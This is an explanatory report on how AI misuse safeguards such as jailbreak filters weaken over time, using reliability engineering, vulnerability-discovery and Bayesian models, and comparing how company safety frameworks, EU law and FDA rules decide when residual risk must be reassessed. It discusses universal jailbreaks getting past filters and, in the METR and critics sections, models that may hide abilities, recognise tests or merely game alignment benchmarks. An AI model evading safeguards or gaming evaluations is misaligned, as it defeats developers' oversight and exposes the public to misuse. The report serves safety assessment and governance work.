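The hazard at time t is (k/η) × (t/η)^(k−1), where η sets the time scale. It rises if k is above 1, falls if k is below 1 and stays constant if k equals 1. The table compares three invented safeguards that all last six months on average.

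| Hazard | k | Still works after 3 months | Still works after 12 months | Chance of 3 more months after surviving 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.5 | 37% | 14% | 79% |
| Constant | 1 | 61% | 14% | 61% |
| Rising | 2 | 82% | 4% | 17% |

Whether it makes sense to replace a safeguard that still works depends on how its hazard changes with age. If the hazard rises, a new safeguard of the same kind is safer than an old one. If it falls, the old safeguard has already survived the dangerous early period, and replacing it starts that period again. A company that installs a new filter every quarter as a precaution could therefore increase its risk of a failure.

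### Gradual decline

A filter that misses a few more requests each month needs a curve for its effectiveness, e(t), instead of a date of failure. Two measurements are not enough to choose the curve. Suppose effectiveness is 95% at release and 90% a year later. It may shrink by the same proportion every year:

**e(t) = 0.95 × (0.90/0.95)^t**

Or the share of attempts that gets through may double every year:

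**1 − e(t) = 0.05 × 2^t**

Both curves fit the two measurements exactly. In the first section's example, where 20 attempts a year would succeed without safeguards, the first curve gives 3.8 successes a year by the end of the third year and the second gives 8. A test at the end of the second year would find about 85% effectiveness under the first curve and 80% under the second, and the company would need roughly 400 simulated attempts to tell them apart reliably.

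The average effectiveness of many safeguards can also decline gradually even when each one fails suddenly. Suppose each safeguard stops 95% of attempts until someone breaks it and 40% afterwards, safeguards last six months on average before breaking, and nobody repairs them. Average effectiveness falls smoothly to 73% after three months and 47% after a year, although no single safeguard operates at either level. A developer that saw only the average might plan for steady retraining when it needed an emergency response.

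### Testing and repair

A safeguard may fail without anyone noticing. A shutdown valve, for example, can be stuck for months before an emergency reveals it, so industrial engineers test such valves at regular intervals. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of teaching slides by Lundteigen and Rausand from the Norwegian university NTNU, shows how to calculate the average share of time that such a device spends in a failed state.

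Let τ be the time between tests. A failure can happen at any point in the interval, so on average it goes unnoticed for about half of it. If repair then takes a response time r, the share of time in which the safeguard is not working is approximately:

**λτ/2 + λr**

Suppose a safeguard fails twice a year and takes a week to repair. Harmful events happen at a rate of one a year while it works and 20 a year while it doesn't. The shortcut λτ/2 is slightly too high when failures are this frequent, because a safeguard that has already failed can't fail again before the next test. The table therefore uses the exact average for the fraction of time the safeguard is down unnoticed, 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ))/(λτ).

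| Tests | Response time | Failed and unnoticed | Under repair | Harmful events per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 1 week | 21.3% of the time | 3.8% | 5.8 |
| Monthly | 1 week | 7.9% | 3.8% | 3.2 |
| Monthly | 1 day | 7.9% | 0.5% | 2.6 |
| Weekly | 1 week | 1.9% | 3.8% | 2.1 |
| Weekly | 1 day | 1.9% | 0.5% | 1.5 |

Most of the harm happens while the safeguard is down. With monthly tests and a one-week response, it is down for about 12% of the year, and about 73% of the harmful events happen in that time. With quarterly tests, the figures are 25% and 87%.

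Noticing a safeguard's failures sooner is therefore more useful here than making the working safeguard stronger. Under monthly testing, halving the harm that gets past the working safeguard would prevent about 0.4 events a year, while switching to weekly testing would prevent 1.1.

Lundteigen and Rausand leave out the repair term if the plant shuts down until the repair is finished. An AI company can similarly suspend access until it repairs the safeguard. With monthly tests, this would reduce the expected number of events from 3.2 to about 2.5, but users would lose the service for about two weeks a year. Repairs may also take longer than the one week assumed here. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days before Anthropic restored it with a new filter, although that delay also depended on the government lifting its order.

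HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, guidance from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, limits the shortcut to equipment that is needed no more than once a year and can be repaired quickly compared with the time between tests. People attack a popular chatbot every day, so a failed safeguard can cause harm almost immediately. The share of time the safeguard spends in the failed state is still a valid average. Frequent attacks may even help the developer's monitoring reveal a failure before the next scheduled test.

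The table also assumes that each test reveals every failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, divide failures into those a routine test can reveal and those that stay hidden until a full overhaul. If c is the share the routine test reveals and T is the time between overhauls, the unnoticed share is approximately:

**cλτ/2 + (1 − c)λT/2**

A company that reruns last year's jailbreaks every month may miss a new kind of attack until it hires a fresh red team. Suppose the monthly test reveals 80% of failures and the red team comes once a year. The expected number of harmful events is then about six a year, compared with 3.2 if the monthly test revealed every failure. These monthly tests are therefore no better than quarterly ones that reveal everything. The other 20% of failures account for most of the downtime because they last until the red team finds them.

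### How long a developer has to respond

The calculation so far assumes that harm rises as soon as a safeguard fails. But some crimes take months of work, which gives the developer time to act first. Clymer and colleagues simulated this delay with the uplift model from the previous section.

In the simulation, novices start attempts on random dates. At a chosen moment, a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop working. Averaged over many runs, the risk is steady before the jailbreak, climbs after it, then levels off at a higher value. With the example inputs, the risk crossed the developer's limit three months after the jailbreak appeared. Clymer and colleagues conclude that a developer that can repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would act in time, though they chose the one-month figure arbitrarily.

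The simulation rests on three assumptions:

1. Once the safeguards fail, the assistant behaves as if it had never had any.
2. How fast a person's chance of success grows depends only on their current chance and on the assistant they are using. Someone halfway through a project therefore keeps their progress and continues at the faster pace.
3. The jailbreak doesn't change the number or timing of attempts.

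The first assumption is usually cautious, since account bans or human review may still work after a jailbreak. The third assumption could make the result too optimistic, because news of a jailbreak may attract more attackers and bring the risk to the limit sooner.

The three months start when the jailbreak appears, but the one-month response starts only when the developer notices the problem. If the developer tests every quarter, a jailbreak that appears just after a test could go unnoticed for three months, and the repair would come a month after the risk crossed the limit. With monthly tests, the repair would come within two months. Clymer and colleagues avoid long gaps by having the red team search continuously, including on social media and black markets. Their hypothetical developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what a novice could afford, and it retrains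 its models on newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours.

A one-month response is too slow for harms that take only a few days. Suppose an attack on a company's network takes two days with an unprotected model. Anyone who starts in the first 28 days after the jailbreak appears can finish before a repair on day 30. If a project takes 60 days, nobody who starts after the jailbreak appears can finish in time, although people already well into the work might. Clymer and colleagues leave fast harms as an open problem. For such harms, a developer would need strong safeguards from the start or the ability to cut off access within hours.

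### Updating the failure rate

The hazard rate at release is partly a guess, but a developer can revise it as failures happen. Bayesian updating combines the earlier estimate with the new data. The estimate takes the form of a gamma distribution, which gives a range of possible failure rates and has two settings, a shape a and a rate b. Its average is a/b. After n failures in T months of operation, the average becomes:

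**(a + n) / (b + T)**

A shape of 1 and a rate of 6 months are about equivalent to having seen one failure in six months, so the initial estimate is 1/6 of a failure per month. If the safeguard then fails twice in 12 months, the new estimate is 3/18, which is still 1/6. If it doesn't fail in those 12 months, the estimate falls to 1/18, or one failure every 18 months.

These averages are very uncertain. After two failures in a year, the 95% range for the true rate runs from one failure every 29 months to one every 2.5 months. After a year without failures, there is still a 5% chance that the true rate is at least the original estimate of 1/6 per month.

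This uncertainty also raises the safeguard's forecast chance of survival. If the rate were known to be exactly 1/6 per month, the safeguard would have a 14% chance of working for another year. With the uncertainty that remains after two failures, the chance is 22%, because the rate might be much lower than the average. A safeguard that survives is more likely to be a strong one, so its estimated hazard falls with age even if its true hazard never changes. A developer could easily mistake this falling estimate for evidence that the safeguard is getting stronger.

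*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) applies the same kind of updating to an aircraft that taxis along a runway with the help of a neural network. One safeguard disconnects the network when the network's estimate of the aircraft's position becomes unreliable. In the paper's illustrative figures, the safeguard works in 24 of 32 tests during development, or 75%. It then works in only six of ten cases during operation, which lowers the combined estimate to 30 of 42, or 71%.

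Denney and Pai also raise their estimate of how often the runway markings are hard to see. Together, the two changes increase the estimated chance of an aircraft leaving the runway by 49%, even though none has left it. The risk stays in the same category of the official risk table, so anyone who checked only the category would miss the increase. Operators then let the aircraft stray further before emergency braking starts, and the estimate rises to about 15 times its original value.

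An AI developer could likewise count failures of a filter instead of waiting for people to be harmed. Failures are more common than harms, so the estimate improves sooner. But if nobody looked for failures for a year, the estimated rate would fall as much as if a year of thorough testing had found none.

### Discovery curves from software security

Researchers have long records of security flaws in ordinary software, and they have tried to predict future discoveries from them. A vulnerability-discovery curve, Ω(t), gives the total number of flaws found by time t. If each discovery counts as a failure, the slope of the curve plays the part of the hazard rate. Three of the standard curves are:

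| Curve | Ω(t) | Pattern of discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | At + B | A steady rate |
| Exponential | N(1 − e^(−λt)) | Fast at first, then ever slower |
| Logistic | B / (BCe^(−ABt) + 1) | A slow start, a fast middle and a levelling off |

The letters other than t are constants that researchers fit separately for each curve. The logistic curve reflects the idea that people first learn how a program works, then find many flaws, and finally lose interest as it goes out of date.

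In *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models*, Nguyen and Massacci (2013) tested eight curves of vulnerability discovery on 30 releases of Internet Explorer, Firefox, Chrome and Safari. They fitted each curve to the early data and checked how well it predicted later months. The linear curve did best in the first year after a release, and the logistic curve did best in the second and third. No curve fitted well after that, and none predicted 24 months ahead well enough. For browsers less than a year old, they recommend forecasting only three to six months ahead.

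Companies often replace AI models within a year, so the result for young software is the most relevant. A straight line means a constant rate of discovery, which gives some support for starting with the constant hazard. The result also suggests that a developer should not forecast two years ahead from a few months of jailbreak data.

A curve of discovered flaws can level off because people have stopped looking, rather than because few flaws remain. Nguyen and Massacci note that researchers had stopped looking for flaws in Firefox 2.0 and found them only as a by-product of work on later versions. A fall in reported jailbreaks for an old AI model may likewise mean that testers have moved on to its successor, while criminals continue to use the old one.

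The exponential curve can also understate how long discoveries continue. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) describes the rate of discovery with a power law:

**R = C × t^(−α)**

In this formula, C is roughly the initial rate, and α reflects how much harder each flaw is to find than the last. If people find 12 flaws in the first month and one in the twelfth, a power law that fits both figures gives 0.5 discoveries a month after two years, while an exponential decline gives about 0.07. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* modelled four ways of searching for flaws. The discovery rate for one simple automated method fell to zero within months, but the other three still produced discoveries after ten years.

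A software company can usually remove a faulty line of code completely, but a fix for a jailbreak may stop only the published version. The same weakness can therefore lead to many discoveries, and the total number may never level off.

### Safety cases that change with the evidence

A forecast is useful only if someone acts on it. Companies in aviation and nuclear power set out their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. A safety case for an AI system might include the claim that a filter stops 95% of attempts at biological misuse, supported by a red-team test from March. If the case is only a document, nobody may notice when the March result goes out of date. Engineers were already criticising such neglected documents as "shelf-ware" in 2008, according to Feakins and colleagues.

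In 2015, Denney, Pai and Habli proposed dynamic safety cases, which connect their claims to measurements of the running system so that new data can trigger a change in the argument. Cârlan and colleagues applied the idea to advanced AI in 2024. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Cârlan and colleagues' system as revising a safety case partly automatically. The system ties each claim to safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold, and was demonstrated on an argument about a model's hacking ability.

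For the filter, the indicator might be its miss rate in a weekly test, with a threshold of 5%. If the rate goes above 5%, the claim and any conclusion that depends on it no longer hold. Clymer and colleagues' safety case includes a claim of this kind about the future. The forecast risk has to stay below the limit for the next month, because the developer may need that long to make repairs.

Many monitoring systems provide less information than this requires. *CUBICS* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate how well machine-learning components perform in different situations, notes that monitors typically report only whether the system has broken a rule, not how likely it is to fail. A yes-or-no signal can stop a dangerous action, but a developer can't put it directly into the equations above.

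Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, try to measure confidence continuously. Their method, which they developed with two colleagues, divides confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r observations that support the claim and s that contradict it, the three values are:

- **belief** = r / (r + s + 2)
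- **disbelief** = s / (r + s + 2)
- **uncertainty** = 2 / (r + s + 2)

They tested the method on software that detects traffic cones in a driving simulator. In tests before the drive, the software had detected 2,334 cones and missed 106, so belief started at about 96%. During the drive, the monitor checked ten video frames at a time and counted a violation whenever the software missed at least half of the nearby cones in a frame.

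Ordinary Bayesian updating would react very slowly to violations because the earlier tests outweigh the new data. Ten violations in a row would lower the estimated detection rate only from 95.6% to 95.2%. Herd and Heinemann therefore use a rule that raises confidence slowly while no violations occur and lowers it immediately after one. They also suggest letting uncertainty grow when no new evidence arrives.

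This rule works better as an alarm than as a forecast, because the number it produces is no longer the probability of a failure. The simulator also contains the position of every cone, so the monitor can always detect when the software has missed one. But a chatbot company often doesn't know when its filter has missed a dangerous request, for the same reasons that drift is hard to detect.

AI companies' policies on updating safety cases can be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy that its safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". It welcomes this but says the developer could say more about what would make an update necessary. A stated threshold and a deadline would let outsiders check whether the company had kept its promise.

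### Why the forecasts can be wrong

The most basic difficulty is the small number of failures. If the hazard is constant, estimating its rate to within about 20% takes roughly 100 failures. A company that sees two failures a year would need 50 years of data, far longer than the safeguard would be in use. Distinguishing a rising hazard from a constant one is even harder.

A developer can get more data by combining records from several models if their safeguards are similar enough. To learn more about repairs from a few jailbreaks, Clymer and colleagues suggest that the developer make several variations of each jailbreak a tester finds and give each variation to a different member of the red team. This measures how well the repair process works against a family of attacks, but not how often new families will appear.

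Denney and Pai accept that people may reasonably doubt calculations about very rare events. They prefer to compare the current risk with the risk at approval, because the ratio may be more reliable than either figure. For example, if the estimated damage per success is ten times too high in both years, the ratio is still correct.

Attackers cause a different problem because they can choose when to act. An attacker can keep a jailbreak secret and use it at the best moment, such as the day after an inspection, whereas a valve's failure isn't deliberately timed. Attackers also put more effort into some targets than others, so it may be better to measure a safeguard's life in hours of skilled effort than in months. A safeguard that withstands 6,000 hours on average would last six months if attackers spent 1,000 hours a month on it, but two months if publicity tripled their effort.

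Even a count of hours depends on the method of attack. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (2026) tested seven safeguards for language models. Against an attack that repeatedly altered and recombined prompts, the best safeguard, a filter, cut the success rate from 74% to 3%. A different kind of attack with one thirtieth of the search budget got past the same filter 19% of the time. A developer that tested only the first attack would have greatly overestimated how long the filter would last.

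Several safeguards can also fail from the same cause. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a system with three sensors, at least two of which must work. If 10% of each sensor's failures have a cause that disables all three at once, such as a loss of power, these shared failures account for about 87% of the system's expected downtime. The equivalent for a chatbot is a universal jailbreak that gets past the model's training and both of its filters.

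*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* tested seven safeguards and found signs of this problem. In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, the failure rate calculated from separate tests was lower than the rate measured when the safeguards were used together. The safeguards' failures overlapped, and much of the overlap came from harmful requests that the unprotected model was especially likely to answer. The experiment could not show that particular pairs of methods shared a weakness.

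Response times can also grow when several failures occur together. If five jailbreaks appear in the same week, staff who normally repair one in a week may take a month to get the last one fixed. The formula with λr treats each repair separately, so it understates the downtime when failures cluster.

Finally, the system changes while the company is collecting data. Nguyen and Massacci found that treating Firefox 1.0 and 1.5 as one program produced a trend that neither version had. Counts also depend on definitions. One Firefox problem had a single entry in one database and three in each of two others. Similarly, ten rewordings of one idea could count as one jailbreak or ten.

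Public jailbreak benchmarks have the same weakness. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) measures how much more often models give unsafe answers under attack than without one. The average increase was 7.6 percentage points, compared with 19.8 for text models in the previous edition. MLCommons warns that the lower figure doesn't show that models have become safer, because the new edition covers different models and uses different prompts, attacks and graders.

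A business that builds on another company's model may not know when that model changes. Lee and colleagues note that the supplier can update the model without notice, which undermines any evidence about the earlier version. The business could ask its supplier to keep a fixed version available or to announce changes in advance.

When a model changes, a developer can keep the old data but should give them less weight. Suppose that after a year without failures, a safeguard's estimated failure rate is 1/18 per month, the mean of a gamma distribution with shape 1 and rate 18. After a major update, the developer halves the shape and rate parameters, which keeps the estimate at 1/18 but gives the evidence behind it half as much weight. If the safeguard then fails once in the next month, the estimate rises to 0.15 per month, compared with 0.11 if the old data had kept their full weight. The choice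 of one half is a judgement about how similar the two versions are, and the developer can check it by running the same attacks on both.

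## Who accepts the residual risk, and when must the decision be reopened?

For most general-purpose AI models, the developer decides whether the residual risk is low enough for release and whether it is still low enough months later. The largest developers have published frameworks that describe how they decide about the most severe risks, and the European Union has added legal duties. Most of these rules are more specific about the release decision than about when to reopen it.

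### Three acceptance rules

The simplest rule is a fixed threshold, such as the American aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. It is easy to apply if people can measure the risk, but a company whose risk is just below the threshold has no reason to reduce it further.

British safety law instead requires employers to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). In a 1949 case about a coal mine, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a safeguard only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. HSE, the workplace-safety regulator, also treats a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as intolerable, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the employer must keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate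 to its benefit.

Under a marginal-risk rule, a company accepts a system if it adds little to what people could already do with other tools.

These rules can give opposite answers. In the earlier invented example, rivals catch up with a model after its release. At release, attackers use it in an average of one successful attack a year, of which 0.9 would not have happened without it. Two years later, they use it in an average of four a year, of which only 0.4 would not have happened without it. Suppose that each successful attack causes $10 million in damage, that another safeguard would halve the number of successful attacks for $30 million a year, and that a cost is grossly disproportionate if it is more than three times the benefit.

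| Rule, with invented limits | At release | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 2 successes a year | Accept | Reject |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Accept without the extra safeguard | Accept only with it |
| No more than 0.5 added successes a year | Reject | Accept |

The first two rules become stricter as the model becomes more dangerous, while the marginal-risk rule becomes more lenient. A company that used the fixed limit at release and the marginal-risk rule two years later could approve the model both times.

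### Google's framework

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers the models of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, has four main steps:

1. **Inherent risk.** Google tests what a model could do without safeguards. It compares the results with "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm, and with lower "tracked" levels for significant harm. If the model reaches none of them, Google accepts the risk.
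2. **Safeguards.** If the model reaches a level, Google adds measures such as refusal training, monitoring, account bans and protection against theft of the model's parameters.
3. **Residual risk.** Google assesses how well the safeguards work, for example with red-team tests. For a critical level, it also writes a safety case.
4. **Acceptance.** An "appropriate governance function" decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. Google does not name the people or committee.

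For misuse, Google considers how effective the safeguards are, how widely it will offer the model and how often people have attempted similar misuse, rather than setting a numerical limit. It also considers other companies' models, since a model adds less risk if an equally capable one with few safeguards is already public.

Google carries out a new capability assessment for a later version of a model only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Google must also believe that this increase could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

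Weaker safeguards alone would therefore not trigger a new capability assessment. That is partly reasonable, because the assessment measures what a model can do without safeguards, which doesn't change when a filter gets worse. Google says that after release, its residual-risk assessments, safety cases and safeguards "may be updated as a result of post-market monitoring", and the governance body must review any material update to a safety case. The real gap is that Google doesn't say how far a safeguard's effectiveness would have to fall before it had to make an update.

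Google makes a firmer promise about models that might undermine human control. Once it can no longer rule out that a model could do this without safeguards, it will periodically assess the residual risk, though it doesn't say how often.

### How Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta decide

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (now in its second version) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* cover the same decisions. This report describes the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework.

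| Developer | Who decides | By what measure | What reopens the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | An unnamed governance body | Acceptable residual risk, judged case by case | Capability gains in a new version, and possibly the results of monitoring |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Whether the benefits justify the remaining risk | A report every three to six months, or a much more capable or riskier model |
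| OpenAI | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Whether safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | A new or unexpectedly capable model, or a major change in how the company offers it |
| Meta | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | Risk no higher than "moderate" once safeguards are in place | Any change that materially alters the earlier assessment |

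Anthropic is the only one of the four with a fixed schedule for reporting on all its public models. Each report must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and describe noteworthy changes to those safeguards. But between reports, only a new, more capable or riskier model requires a separate analysis. If a safeguard failed the day after a report, Anthropic might repair it at once, but the policy would not require a new public assessment for up to six months.

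A schedule also doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a failure. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's second report, describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters that the company had previously missed. When Anthropic disclosed the gap, it retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though the rating stayed at or below "low". The gap lasted almost twice as long as the maximum interval between reports, so the reporting schedule alone could not have limited it.

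Meta has the broadest trigger. It promises to update its published report promptly after any change that materially alters its risk assessment, and a weakened filter could qualify. Its examples are a major incident and wider access, such as releasing the parameters of a previously closed model. But Meta doesn't say that anyone has to approve the model again after such a change.

Meta also gives a rare numerical criterion. On BioTIER, a test of requests that could help someone develop biological weapons, the model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under typical jailbreak attacks. The second figure would allow attacks to succeed on up to 60% of requests. At that rate, if the results were independent, an attacker who sent five different requests would have about a 99% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. Meta describes the figures as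 an illustration, may raise them for riskier models and has other requirements, but they show that a precise limit can be easy to meet.

OpenAI's 2025 list of triggers includes changes, such as letting customers fine-tune a model, that make earlier safety reports no longer applicable. This covers one cause of decay that the company controls, but does not clearly cover a filter that becomes less effective because attackers have learned to evade it.

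### What European law requires

Articles 9 and 72 of the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 9 requires providers to manage risk throughout a system's life. They must reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and add safeguards against those they can't eliminate. The residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must then be "judged to be acceptable". The article sets no numerical limit, and the provider usually makes that judgement.

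Article 72 requires providers to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. Article 9 requires them to use these data to look for further risks. If monitoring shows that a filter has weakened, the provider has to reconsider whether the residual risk is acceptable, even if nobody has changed the system. The two articles therefore cover decay better than most company frameworks.

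The Act originally applied both articles from 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In 2026, the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

The models behind chatbots come under separate rules for general-purpose AI, which have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, and providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice from July 2025, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed and Meta declined to sign.

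Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter must define acceptable risk in advance and monitor their models after release. They must also update their report to the EU's AI Office if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification for accepting the risk no longer holds. Google's framework uses nearly the same test, but only after a gain in capability. Under the Code, evidence of a failed safeguard could be enough to require an update without such a gain.

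Signatories must also send an update on their most capable models at least every six months. One exception is for models whose capabilities, behaviour and access to tools have not changed. This exception is poorly suited to safeguard decay, because a safeguard can weaken while the model stays the same. The Code's other trigger would then work only if the company noticed the problem itself.

### Plans for future changes to medical devices

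American medical-device law is more precise about which changes need a new approval. In December 2022, Congress allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan with their application for a device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for the plan to include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A significant change outside the plan usually requires one.

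Suppose a company sells software that detects strokes on brain scans and plans to retrain it every year on scans from more hospitals. The plan might require each new version to find at least 95% of the strokes in a test set that the company never uses for training. The company could not then release a version that found 94%, even if it had good reasons to. By contrast, AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether a change is "material", after seeing the results.

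The plan covers only changes that the manufacturer makes to the device. If the software becomes less accurate because hospitals buy new scanners, the FDA has to rely on other rules, such as those on reporting malfunctions and injuries. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision. Under Article 43, planned changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning do not require a new assessment if the provider described them in the first one.

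AI developers could use such plans for their frequent changes to filters. Under one, Anthropic could have loosened Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026 only after showing that the number of dangerous requests the new filter missed was within an agreed limit.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives the kind of argument a company uses to justify accepting residual risk. On misalignment, in which a model pursues goals that its developers did not intend, Anthropic makes eight main claims. These include that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. It concludes that the risk is low, up from "very low" six months earlier.

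METR, an independent research organisation, reviewed this part of Anthropic's risk report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

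The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they couldn't check its evidence independently. Anthropic could veto the review or redact parts of it but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed it.

METR's reason for agreeing affects how long the acceptance should last. If the risk is low because the models lack certain abilities, the argument holds only until they gain them, and Anthropic is working to make its models more capable. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, also relied partly on limited capabilities. Anthropic argued then that its assessment would also apply to future models within a stated scope. Readers can use that scope to judge when the old argument no longer applies.

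METR had more access when it examined the separate danger that AI might greatly speed up AI research. METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on this subject. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

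Outsiders can't fully check that conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. An outside review can therefore add confidence that someone independent has looked, without giving the public enough information to judge for itself.

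### Confidence and precision

Some critics think the process implies more confidence than the evidence allows. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't make structured, standard claims about risk that others could cleanly verify. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. It is hard to tell whether a model that does well on an alignment benchmark is safer or has merely learned to do well on the benchmark. An auditor can check that a company followed its framework, but this doesn't establish that the risk is acceptable.

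Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve subjective judgement. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. Its August report lists ways its argument could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

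These admissions are useful, but the reader still gets a rating such as "low". The rating would be more informative if the company also stated which findings would raise it. A later reader could then check whether any had occurred.

Numerical limits require more precision than anyone has. Experts' estimates of the same risk can differ by a factor of ten or more. Even defining a limit can be difficult. Anthropic says its threshold for AI that doubles the rate of AI progress "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July. Among other things, it had to decide what to do if AI tools greatly sped up research while progress slowed for other reasons.

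The usual reply is that a wrong number is easier to find and correct than a vague word. A compromise is to set limits only on what a developer can measure, as safety performance indicators do. The developer could promise to reconsider its approval if a filter's miss rate or repair time passed a stated limit, without claiming to know the total risk. Google, Anthropic and Meta publish no such general trigger for their safeguards.

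### When every developer points to the others

Marginal-risk reasoning can be correct for each company and still lead to a bad result overall. Suppose four developers offer similar models, each of which leads to three successful attacks a year. If one developer withdraws its model, the attackers switch to another, so the total stays at 12. Each developer can truthfully report that its marginal risk is zero. But if all four halved the share of attempts that got past their safeguards, and attackers had no other tools, successful attacks would fall from 12 to six a year.

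Google defines its misuse thresholds by comparison with a world without generative AI, but it considers other companies' models when deciding whether to accept the risk. It can therefore accept the risk of a model that crosses a threshold partly because a rival's model has weak safeguards. If the rival then fixes its safeguards, that reason no longer holds, but Google does not list such a change among the conditions for a new capability assessment.

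Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The company now argues that it needs to consider competitors, because if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. It accepts that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

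Anthropic also limits how it can use the argument. Its reports must acknowledge a significant absolute risk even if Anthropic contributes little to it. If Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk when the industry's overall risk is high, it must compare its safeguards with competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that these reports let the company signal that the industry's risk is unacceptably high even when it decides to continue.

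Critics mainly object that Anthropic can continue even if it can't show that the risk is under control. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports objections from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including that the new policy abandons the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally in that situation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He also argued that a company at the frontier has more influence over the rest of the industry, and listed costly steps Anthropic had taken for safety, such as its strong biology filters.

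Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It also promises to delay if all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither promise covers the case in which one close competitor is careless, where the pressure to continue is greatest. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

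The marginal-risk argument is strongest when an equally capable model is free to download, because no closed developer can keep the ability from attackers. It is much weaker among a few closed developers, who could all strengthen their safeguards if a regulator required it. The argument also gives developers less reason to repair a decayed safeguard, since they can justify accepting the higher residual risk by pointing to a rival with even worse safeguards.

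### Approvals that expire

Under all these frameworks, an approved model normally stays in service until someone finds a reason to reconsider. An expiring approval instead lasts for a set time, after which the developer has to restrict the model unless new evidence shows that the residual risk is still acceptable. Expiry matters most when a safeguard weakens without anyone noticing, because no incident or test result then prompts a review.

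Article 44 of the AI Act already limits certificates from outside assessors to four or five years, depending on the type of system, and the provider needs a new assessment to extend them. But most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own systems and don't need a certificate. Four years is also far too long to wait before reassessing a safeguard that attackers might break within months.

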